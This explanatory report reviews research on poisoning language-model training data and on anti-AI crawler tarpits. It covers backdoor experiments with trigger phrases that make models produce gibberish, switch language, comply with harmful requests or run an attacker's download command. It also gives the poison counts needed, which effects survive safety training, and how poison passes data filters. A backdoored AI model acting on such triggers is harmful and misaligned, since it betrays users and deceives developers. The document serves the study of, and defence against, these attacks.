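No one appears to have published results from a large-scale pretraining run with Markov babble in the data. Theis and Wijesooriya called the subject unstudied, and their own test is the closest to such a run. The experiment wouldn't be especially expensive. Making babble 5% of a training set as large as those the FineWeb team used for its test models would take 1.4 billion tokens of it, which an ordinary computer can generate.

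A careful comparison would train one model on clean text, a second on the same text with 5% replaced by babble, and a third on the clean text with that 5% left out. By the scaling law, the missing text alone should add about 0.006 nats to the loss, so any further increase in the second model's loss would come from the babble itself. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the researchers would have to repeat each run several times. They would also need babble of different orders and from many source texts, both as whole pages and inside real articles, because a model might learn to recognise one tarpit's output but still have trouble with the output of a thousand different ones.

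## Training experiments with targeted poison

Implanting a hidden behaviour in a model takes far less text than damaging the model generally. In the research Nagy seems to have had in mind, 250 documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. The research came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Like tarpit pages, the documents were partly nonsense, which helps explain why people apply the result to tarpits.

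### Gibberish after a trigger

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget according to the Chinchilla paper. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each set at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

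Each poisoned document began with an extract from a real one, followed by the trigger, a short tag that was the same in every document. The rest was gibberish, made up of several hundred tokens drawn at random from a large vocabulary and different in each document.

To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 extracts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end. They measured the output's perplexity, which is low for normal writing and high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly broken down by that point.

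The table shows the results with 250 poisoned documents. The last column gives approximate values from late in training, taken from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison's share of tokens | Training tokens per poisoned document | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million | 240 |
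| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion | 400 to 500 |

The attack worked at every size, even though the largest model's training data contained only one poisoned document per billion tokens. The effect was weakest in the smallest model, but with 500 documents all four sizes ended up between about 355 and 460. With 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

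Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. Souly and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor makes a model worse in general. They used a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, which they had trained to switch from English to German after a trigger. Its scores on eight standard tests were all within one percentage point of the clean model's.

Random tokens without a trigger have no comparable effect. In tests by Ru and colleagues, they raised the loss on clean text by only about 1%, even though their share of the training data was about 125,000 times the poison's share of the 13-billion-parameter model's data.

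### Why the count matters more than the share

Suppose a phrase occurs in b poisoned documents, where gibberish always follows it, and in c clean documents, where ordinary text does. A predictor that goes by the phrase alone and matches the training data exactly will expect gibberish after it with probability:

b / (b + c)

The size of the training set doesn't appear in this formula. If a tag occurs in 250 poisoned documents and no clean ones, the probability is 250/250, or 100%, whether the rest of the set has a million documents or a billion. But if the gibberish follows a common phrase like "at the end of", which also occurs in 10 million clean documents, the probability is 250/10,000,250, or about 0.0025%, and adding more clean text lowers it further.

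Markov babble consists almost entirely of such common phrases. Real pages contain the same phrases with sensible continuations, so the effect of babble on a model's predictions depends on the ratio of babble to real text. The formula overstates this effect, because a good predictor also uses the rest of the page to distinguish babble from real text.

By this formula, a single poisoned document with a unique tag would be enough. In practice, 100 failed, because training changes a model only slightly at each step. Each poisoned document makes the model a little more likely to produce gibberish after the tag, and the clean documents in between do little to reverse this, since they don't contain the tag. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on the number of training steps that include poison. When they put more poisoned samples in each step, the attack on the Pythia model needed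 more of them in total.

The pattern is also very simple. All 250 documents train the model to switch to gibberish at the tag, which it can do without memorising any of the random tokens. Babble pages have much less in common. One may contain "the cat watches the sea" and the next "the bird watches the cat". In all of them, words further back have no bearing on what comes next, but the model learns from every ordinary page that they do.

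Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor, at least in fine-tuning, where a finished model is trained further on a smaller dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it produce lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's traits from such data if both started out identical. Every request for a list included the name Michael.

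When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had produced for other users without the German instruction. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. More training on the original 5,000 lists didn't have this effect, and neither did the mixture with the name removed from the poisoned requests.

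Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists alone can't show whether the German goes with the name or with the number task, because every example has both. The clean lists have the task without the name, which makes the name the better predictor of the German. The researchers found the same pattern in an image classifier. They mislabelled 500 pictures of digits that had a white patch in the corner. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits with no patch, the classifier got 60.5% of other patched digits wrong, up from 9.8%.

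The reasoning behind the mixture bound implies that contrast with clean text should instead weaken the effect of babble, because the contrast helps a model tell the two apart. Clarke and colleagues didn't test this.

A mathematical analysis shows how a backdoor can leave ordinary performance almost untouched. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two groups. An attacker takes a share π of the training points in one group, shifts them by a distance α in a chosen direction and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and the question is how large it must be for the attack to succeed when π is small:

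simple linear classifier: α is proportional to π^(−1/2)

neuron that adapts to the trigger: α is proportional to π^(−1/4)

If the attacker poisons only a hundredth as many points, the trigger must be 10 times as strong for the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong for the adaptable neuron. In both cases, accuracy on unmarked points changes by an amount on the order of π², which is one in a million when π is 0.1%. Seddik and Seddik present their result as consistent with the language model experiments, but it doesn't explain why a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough in those experiments. In their formulas, a smaller share of poison still requires a stronger trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same tag throughout.

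### How many documents other behaviours need

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to answer in German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger and fitted a formula to the results, where n is the number of training examples and b is the number of poisoned ones:

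success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

By this formula, a success rate of 70% takes about 23 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 27 out of 100,000, so an attacker needs about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit the same data, so the exact form means little.

Other behaviours take more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model send a hidden request to an outside program. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250.

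The most demanding pretraining test involved agents, models that act on a computer instead of only writing text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. The poison linked a trigger to a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The researchers then used only clean data to train the models to operate a computer by typing commands.

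Each agent had 32 attempts at every test request, and a request counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, and for 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string inserted into text that the agent had to read. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked for 1.4% of requests.

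| Behaviour after the trigger | Stage poisoned | Poisoned documents or examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 | Failed |
| Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Answers in German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | Over 80% success |
| Hidden request to a program | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | Failed |
| Hidden request to a program | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Often worked |
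| Attacker's command, rare string | Pretraining | 2,500 | 1.4% of requests |
| Attacker's command, rare string | Pretraining | About 500,000 | 10.5% of requests |
| Attacker's command, file path | Pretraining | About 500,000 | 92.7% of requests |

The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but had far less effect. The behaviour they were meant to teach was more complicated and had to last through several further stages of training. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

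Larger models were easier to poison in the agent experiments. With the file-path trigger and the same data, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Nobody has published such a test on models as large as today's leading ones. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

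### Which effects last through later training

After pretraining, a company trains a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor before this later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already tested which effects of poisoning remain after it, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, with poison making up 0.1% of the data, and then used clean data to train them as chatbots. The poisoned documents imitated chats, and the researchers tested four kinds of attack separately.

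| What the poison taught | Trigger | After chat and safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeat the prompt, which may hold private text | Yes | The effect remained |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefer one product, or state a chosen falsehood | No | The effect remained |

Zhang and colleagues then tried smaller amounts of the gibberish poison. It still clearly worked at 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about 170,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000, so the two studies agree fairly well, although Zhang's reports the amount of poison as a percentage and Souly's as a number of documents.

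The gibberish poison did no general harm either. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the training data included 100 million tokens of chats that ended in random characters, but without the trigger the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than the clean ones. The agent models also kept their abilities. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

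Later training seems to remove a behaviour mainly when it teaches the opposite. Safety training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which opposes a backdoor for complying with them, but it includes no examples of the gibberish trigger followed by a sensible answer. Souly and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. They took the models that switched to German and trained them to answer German questions in English. As few as 100 such examples cut the GPT-3.5 Turbo backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and similar training brought the Pythia model's close to zero.

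Zhang and colleagues suggest that the harmful-request attack may also have failed because the models were not capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. They noticed that the trigger still changed those models' answers, often into incoherent text.

If babble did leave a model slightly less coherent, later training would probably oppose that too, since it consists of coherent questions and answers.

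### False claims without a trigger

The attack on beliefs is the closest of the four to a tarpit, because it has no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as which of two rivers is longer. Their imitation chats contained 40 differently worded questions about each pair, always with the same answer, which was false for the factual pairs. The trained models tended to favor that answer when questions were worded in new ways.

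The subject functions much like a trigger here because few ordinary documents compare the two rivers. This makes c in the formula small and leaves the false answer with little competition. Planting a falsehood about something that millions of pages describe correctly should take far more text.

Markov babble made from a medical textbook also contains false statements, but it would rarely repeat the same one. A drug might cure a disease on one page and cause it on another. Even if such pages outnumbered the accurate ones on a rare disease, they wouldn't teach a model a particular false treatment.

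ShieldFont's altered text is closer to the attack on beliefs. Its word pairs are fixed, so every site that uses the font would expose a model to the same false association, such as "engine" for "horse". But both words are common, and correct uses on other sites would vastly outnumber the altered ones. A model could plausibly learn a wrong meaning this way only for a rare word.

### Filters and other defences

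The figure of 250 counts poisoned documents in the training set, not pages published online. Souly and colleagues mixed their poison directly into the training data and do not describe passing it through a quality filter first. They leave filtering and detecting backdoors in trained models to future work. Zhang and colleagues added their poison to clean text from an already filtered dataset, as did Hu and colleagues. If only one poisoned page in a hundred survived filtering, an attacker would have to get 25,000 pages crawled to place 250 in the training set.

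A published pipeline might well filter out the gibberish documents. Much of each document is random pieces of words from many languages, which should give it a very high perplexity and a low score for English. Zhang and colleagues concede that perplexity filters may detect their gibberish. Markov babble uses ordinary words and phrases, so it would probably pass such filters more easily, but it is less dangerous. Whether a page passes a filter is therefore a poor measure of the harm it can do.

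Fluent poison is harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues expect most filters to let through their documents about products and facts, which are in plain English. In the agent experiments, documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose worked better than imitation chats, and they should also be harder to detect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on fine-tuning data with 100 fluent poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. Most of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of a possible 1. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also describes poison that can survive defences applied to the data.

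Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, because a small amount is enough. That is true of the gibberish attack, which needs only 250 documents, so a filter that removed 99% of 25,000 would still leave enough. Their own results suggest more room for error. A filter that removed 99.5% of their 500,000 poisoned documents would leave 2,500, and in comparable single runs, that reduction lowered the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%. A 1.4% success rate would still worry a company whose agents handle millions of requests.

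An attacker can also choose where to put the text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies ignored how poison interacts with data cleaning. They developed an analysis called HalfLife to estimate how much planted text gets through crawling and cleaning, and applied it to public discussion sections. They conclude that poisoning through comments is feasible.

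Comments have two advantages over tarpit pages. They appear on someone else's page, where the main article may pass the filters, and comments spread over many established sites would avoid a crawler's limit on obscure domains. But an automated comment of pure babble would probably be no more harmful than babble anywhere else, so the method is better suited to people who want to plant a particular message.

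Some defences apply after filtering. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting training text to remove the poison's effect. Nvidia already rewrites low-rated pages, though for a different reason. A rewriting model would probably drop a meaningless tag but might keep a false claim, since a faithful rewrite preserves the text's claims. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, which works even if nobody knows the trigger.

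Anthropic argues that the low number of poisoned documents needed helps attackers less than it seems, because their main difficulty was getting text into the training set. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Tarpit operators also face the difficulty of getting their text into the training set.

### Applying the result to tarpits

Nagy argues, in effect, that if 250 bad documents can ruin a model, a tarpit that serves millions must have ruined many. Levine's server sends 250 pages every ten seconds, so by this reasoning it would have ruined models even if only a tiny fraction of its pages ended up in training data.

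Adding 250 pages of babble to a model's training data is not enough to ruin it. GPT-4o mini often found incoherent lines in a sample of just 20,000 FineWeb documents, so the full 15 trillion tokens must contain far more than 250 incoherent pages, yet models trained on FineWeb write normally and do well on standard tests. The poisoned models in the experiments also worked as usual unless a prompt contained one unusual tag, which made them write gibberish.

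Tarpits might also create triggers by accident. All the pages from one tarpit could contain the same unusual string, perhaps the site's name or part of its links. If text extraction kept the string and a few hundred of the pages remained after data cleaning, a model might learn to produce babble after that string. Nobody appears to have tested this with Markov text, but the gibberish experiments make it plausible.

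The result would disappoint the tarpit's owner, however, because the model would write babble only for the few people who entered that string. The string would also help the model recognise the tarpit's pages during training, which should make the babble even less likely to affect the rest of its writing.

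## What has been found in real datasets, crawls and models

Nonsense got into training data by accident long before anyone used tarpits against AI crawlers. Researchers have traced some of it from the web into open datasets and trained models. More recently, they have also found tarpit pages.

### Spam and machine-made text

C4's strict rules about form didn't keep out machine-generated text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports significant amounts of it, including output from translation programs, among the 365 million documents in the English part of the dataset. The audit doesn't examine how this text affects a model, and machine translation is much closer to ordinary prose than Markov babble is.

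*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 2.14% of the Chinese text in mC4, the multilingual version of C4, was polluted with phrases from pornography, gambling and similar spam. Some of the spam was on real pages. One page from a news site had mostly normal content, but spam filled the top and bottom, and a single gambling phrase occurred 67 times.

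Spam also affected the tokenizer of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, and developers build its vocabulary from a large sample of text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A long phrase therefore becomes one token only if it is very common in the sample.

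GPT-4o's longest Chinese token means "free Japanese porn video to watch", according to an MIT Technology Review report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had six experts label the Chinese tokens with more than two characters. The experts marked 773 as polluted, including 459 from online gambling and 219 from pornography. The paper's table puts those two groups at 40.9% of the long Chinese tokens, but its abstract gives "more than 23%", so the counts are safer to use than the percentages.

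The researchers then asked OpenAI's models to explain or repeat both these tokens and ordinary Chinese ones. GPT-4 Turbo uses an older vocabulary that lacks the spam phrases, so it splits them into several shorter tokens.

| Model | Explains ordinary tokens | Explains spam tokens | Repeats ordinary tokens | Repeats spam tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
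| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |

Junk text caused measurable but narrow damage in this case. GPT-4o explained ordinary tokens about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and failed mainly on phrases that few users would type.

GPT-4o may not have trained on much of the spam. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suppose that the phrases were common in pretraining data and missing from the later stages of training. OpenAI might instead have cleaned the model's training data more thoroughly than the sample it used for the tokenizer. GPT-4o would then have tokens that hardly ever appeared in its training data, and its failures on them would be evidence that the cleaning had worked.

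The paper also estimates how much spam was in OpenAI's training data. Byte-pair encoding creates common tokens first, so a token's number in the vocabulary roughly indicates its frequency. From the number of one token, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, the researchers estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile, an open English dataset, at that rate and built a new vocabulary, the name was token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946.

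The researchers call the result speculation, and they cannot verify it against OpenAI's data. On mC4, where they could check their general method, it gave an estimate of 3.13% when the true figure was 2.14%. A later paper, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), applies the idea to datasets that researchers can open. It builds vocabularies from samples of each dataset and sorts the resulting tokens by subject.

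### A meaningless term that models repeat

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is the name of a laboratory technique that doesn't exist. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and commented on it in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that read straight across the page would have joined them.

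Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, describe a second source of the false term "vegetative electron microscopy". Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used it in English, probably because of a mistranslation. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it. GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. That is plausible, since over 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *How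 Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*. But the researchers had to infer the source from which models make the error, because OpenAI has not published the training text.

The test also prompted models with a snippet of the original paper, the context in which they are most likely to recall the phrase, so the result doesn't show how often it would appear in ordinary use. Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the term in April 2025. A chatbot may have introduced it in some of them, but others could contain the same translation error as the two earlier papers.

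The harm so far has been to the scientific record. Springer Nature retracted one paper over the phrase and several other concerns. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper, saying the editor was "content" with it, but later issued a correction.

As with a trigger, hardly any clean text contains the sentence fragments that lead up to the phrase, so the training data has few correct continuations to outweigh a few bad copies. The case also suggests that a small amount of nonsense can last through several generations of models if its wording is always the same, but the wording of Markov babble varies.

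Researchers have traced another oddity to particular documents in the public training data of Olmo 3. Current models asked for a story with little direction often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) looked for 11 unusual words typical of these stories and found at least one of them in about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories that Olmo 3 was trained on after pretraining. Those 3,053 stories make up fewer than one in a million of all its training documents, yet they had a disproportionate influence on the stories it writes. However, they are coherent stories from a late stage of training, when developers use small, selected datasets. Pages from a tarpit would normally enter during pretraining, when they would be mixed with far more documents.

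### Tarpit pages in Common Crawl and FineWeb

The best evidence on tarpits themselves comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They searched Common Crawl for pages from three running tarpits whose addresses people had disclosed on Reddit, and found 564 distinct documents. They also found one Nepenthes-generated page in FineWeb. Common Crawl captured that page in early 2025, after the original FineWeb paper came out, so it must be in one of the snapshots Hugging Face added later.

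So tarpit text can get through a real pipeline into a dataset that people train on, but the amounts are tiny. If the FineWeb page has 500 tokens, it makes up about one part in 30 billion of a 15-trillion-token dataset. At that length, all 564 documents would contain fewer than 300,000 tokens. There are more of them than the 250 poisoned documents Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, but they share no trigger.

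The search must have undercounted trap text, because it covered only three traps and Common Crawl doesn't crawl any that robots.txt disallows. A company whose crawler ignores robots.txt could have collected far more of this text. Dividing one by 564 also wouldn't give a survival rate, because FineWeb doesn't include every snapshot in which the 564 documents might appear.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran tarpit output through reproductions of public cleaning pipelines. The pipelines kept 16.4% of the output as served, and 91.9% when the researchers added a full stop to the end of each paragraph.

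Adding a full stop to the end of a paragraph changes almost nothing except whether it passes rules on closing punctuation, such as C4's and Dolma's. The test page from *Frankenstein* passed those rules only on the assumption that its paragraphs ended in full stops, and this result shows how much that assumption matters. The rules also offer little protection, since an operator could add the full stops with one line of code.

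At a survival rate of 16.4%, it would take about 1.8 billion served pages to leave the 300 million needed to make up 1% of a dataset the size of FineWeb. At 91.9%, it would take about 330 million. GPTBot took 151 million pages from Silvers's site in five months, so at the higher survival rate one such site could supply enough in about 11 months.

Deduplicating a whole crawl, counting tokens by domain or applying a strict final classifier could stop most of the babble, but it isn't safe to assume that ordinary cleaning removes nearly all of it.

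### What developers have disclosed

No published case shows that a tarpit made a model worse. No major developer appears to have announced finding babble in its training data, removing it or measuring any harm from it. OpenAI is one of the few companies to have acknowledged that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, according to a Russian article relaying a piece by the website MakeUseOf. As the article notes, this proves nothing. A crawler can encounter a trap without any of the text reaching a model.

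The companies' silence also proves little. A company whose usual filters had removed the babble would have no reason to announce it, and might not even know, since a filter that discards billions of pages doesn't record why each one was written. If babble had done damage, the company would have good reasons to keep quiet, because disclosure could worry customers and investors and show tarpit operators what works.

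Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that tarpits have noticeably harmed a company's model. Suppose also that the company would stay silent with a probability of 90% if that had happened and 98% if it hadn't. After hearing nothing, the person should lower the estimate to:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 9.3%

Open datasets are more informative because anyone can search them. The current count is based on only three tarpits, and searching FineWeb or Common Crawl for many more would improve it. The results still couldn't establish whether companies that run their own crawlers collect babble.

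### From babble to faulty code

Some opponents of AI have moved from babble to text that looks normal but is wrong. The best-known project is Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages, and the links lead crawlers to what the project calls a "practically endless stream of poisoned training data". *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the data includes code with logic errors and other bugs.

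The project's stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it regards as a threat to humanity, unlike tarpit makers who mainly want crawlers off their servers. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies, but outsiders can't easily check this.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked samples of Poison Fountain code by hand and found invented facts, broken logic or misused programming interfaces in 66.5% of them. They then ran the samples through the cleaning steps for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. If faulty and sound samples passed at the same rate, about 62% of the samples served would be faulty and still pass.

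The pipeline checks a file's format and structure, and Poison Fountain's files are normal in both. They avoid the trade-off between damage and acceptance seen with ShieldFont, because one wrong character can make code fail while the code still looks ordinary.

The high pass rate depends on the code reaching a pipeline like StarCoder2's, which is meant for source files from code repositories. Poison Fountain's code arrives on web pages, which a company might instead send through its pipeline for web text. A ban like C4's on curly brackets, which many programming languages use, would then remove most of the code, whether or not it works.

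How much harm the surviving code would do is also uncertain. Models already learn to program from ordinary GitHub code, which has bugs too. Planted errors that vary from file to file would probably matter most for a little-used library, where a few hundred wrong examples might outnumber the right ones. A company can also check Poison Fountain's code by running and testing it, which it can't do with prose.

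*Miasma*, a free program, combines this material with a tarpit. When a crawler requests a page, Miasma fetches text from Poison Fountain and adds links that lead back to itself. Its documentation describes a setup with five links on each page and a depth limit of eight. The first page leads to five, those lead to 25, and so on, which adds up to:

1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5⁷ = 97,656 pages

This matches the documentation's figure of about 100,000 pages per scraper, or around 250 megabytes compressed. The same setup limits each crawler to about one request a second, so fetching all the pages would take about 27 hours.

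If compression shrinks the text to a third of its size and each token takes up four bytes, one full visit delivers about 190 million tokens. Roughly 800 such sites would have to feed the same crawler to supply 150 billion tokens, even if cleaning removed nothing. By default, all of them would get their text from Poison Fountain. Deduplication would remove any document it served twice, and a developer could download examples from the same address to train a detector.

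### How many people use these tools

Public discussion suggests that few people serve babble to scrapers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dated between November 2022 and June 2026, and used a language model to find those that described some action against AI. It found 3,312, of which 151 concerned data poisoning. They also counted mentions of named tools, and found 64 of Poison Fountain, nine of Miasma, eight of Nepenthes and three of iocaine. Glaze and Nightshade, which alter images to protect artists' work, had more than 900 combined.

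These figures measure discussion rather than use. In a separate sample of 465 threads about nine tools, including Glaze and a detector of AI-written text, only 57 contained a claim that someone had used one. People who run servers may also discuss tarpits elsewhere, so Reddit threads can't show how many have been installed. For comparison, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

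Businesses have begun to try similar methods under the name "honeypotting", which Digiday described in July 2026 as luring bots into plausible but useless pages. Simon Wistow, co-founder of Fastly, which delivers web pages for other companies, said some large online shops were using it with initial success, but he didn't name them. He mainly wants to make scraping too expensive. He also wants models to take in "statistically coherent nonsense", which he distinguishes from political falsehoods.

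A maze uses computing resources on both sides. Wistow gave the example of a bot that looks at 20 million maze pages in five days, which means someone has to generate and serve about 46 pages a second. Frederick Jahn, who runs an AI company, called honeypotting a gimmick because the scrapers that matter most disguise themselves well enough that sites never send them into the maze. If he is right, mazes mainly catch crude bots.

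| Method | Claim | Known use | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Damages models | 64 mentions in the Reddit data | Most sampled code is faulty, and 93.6% passes a code pipeline. No measured harm to a model |
| Miasma | Traps scrapers and feeds them about 100,000 poisoned pages each | Nine mentions in the Reddit data | None published |
| Honeypotting | Raises scrapers' costs and pollutes their models | A small group of publishers and online shops | None published |

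### False claims and live search

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages, is the best-known large-scale case of fluent falsehood. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 of the network's false claims and reported in March 2025 that 33% of the answers repeated them. Some prompts were neutral, but others assumed the claim was true or imitated someone who wanted to spread it. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues challenged the alarm over such results in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. In their smaller test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. They argued that these references resulted more from a lack of reliable coverage of some subjects than from successful manipulation of the models.

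Neither test shows that the network changed a model through training. Many chatbots can search the web while they compose an answer, and a link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the page that way. An auditor could separate the two routes by asking the same question with search switched off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from a search result.

When a chatbot searches the web, it opens a few of the results and gives the model their text along with the user's question. These pages skip the deduplication and quality classification applied to training data. Each is also one of only a handful, whereas in training it would be one among billions. If three of five pages repeat the same false claim, the model may well repeat it too, even if it learned nothing false in training. The main defences are the search engine's ranking and the model's own judgment. The effect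 ends when the page disappears from the results, since reading it doesn't change the model.

Markov babble has little chance of affecting a chatbot's answers through live search. Search engines are unlikely to rank a meaningless page highly, and site owners who follow Miasma's instructions keep search engines out anyway. A chatbot that did open such a page could usually recognize it as nonsense.

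Fluent but false text can also still reach training data, for instance through comments. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot of late 2025 and found comment sections on 3.4% of them, or about 6,200 pages. They also found that only some kinds of poisoned text survive when a company has a language model rewrite its training pages, and that automated advertisements are not a workable way to plant text.
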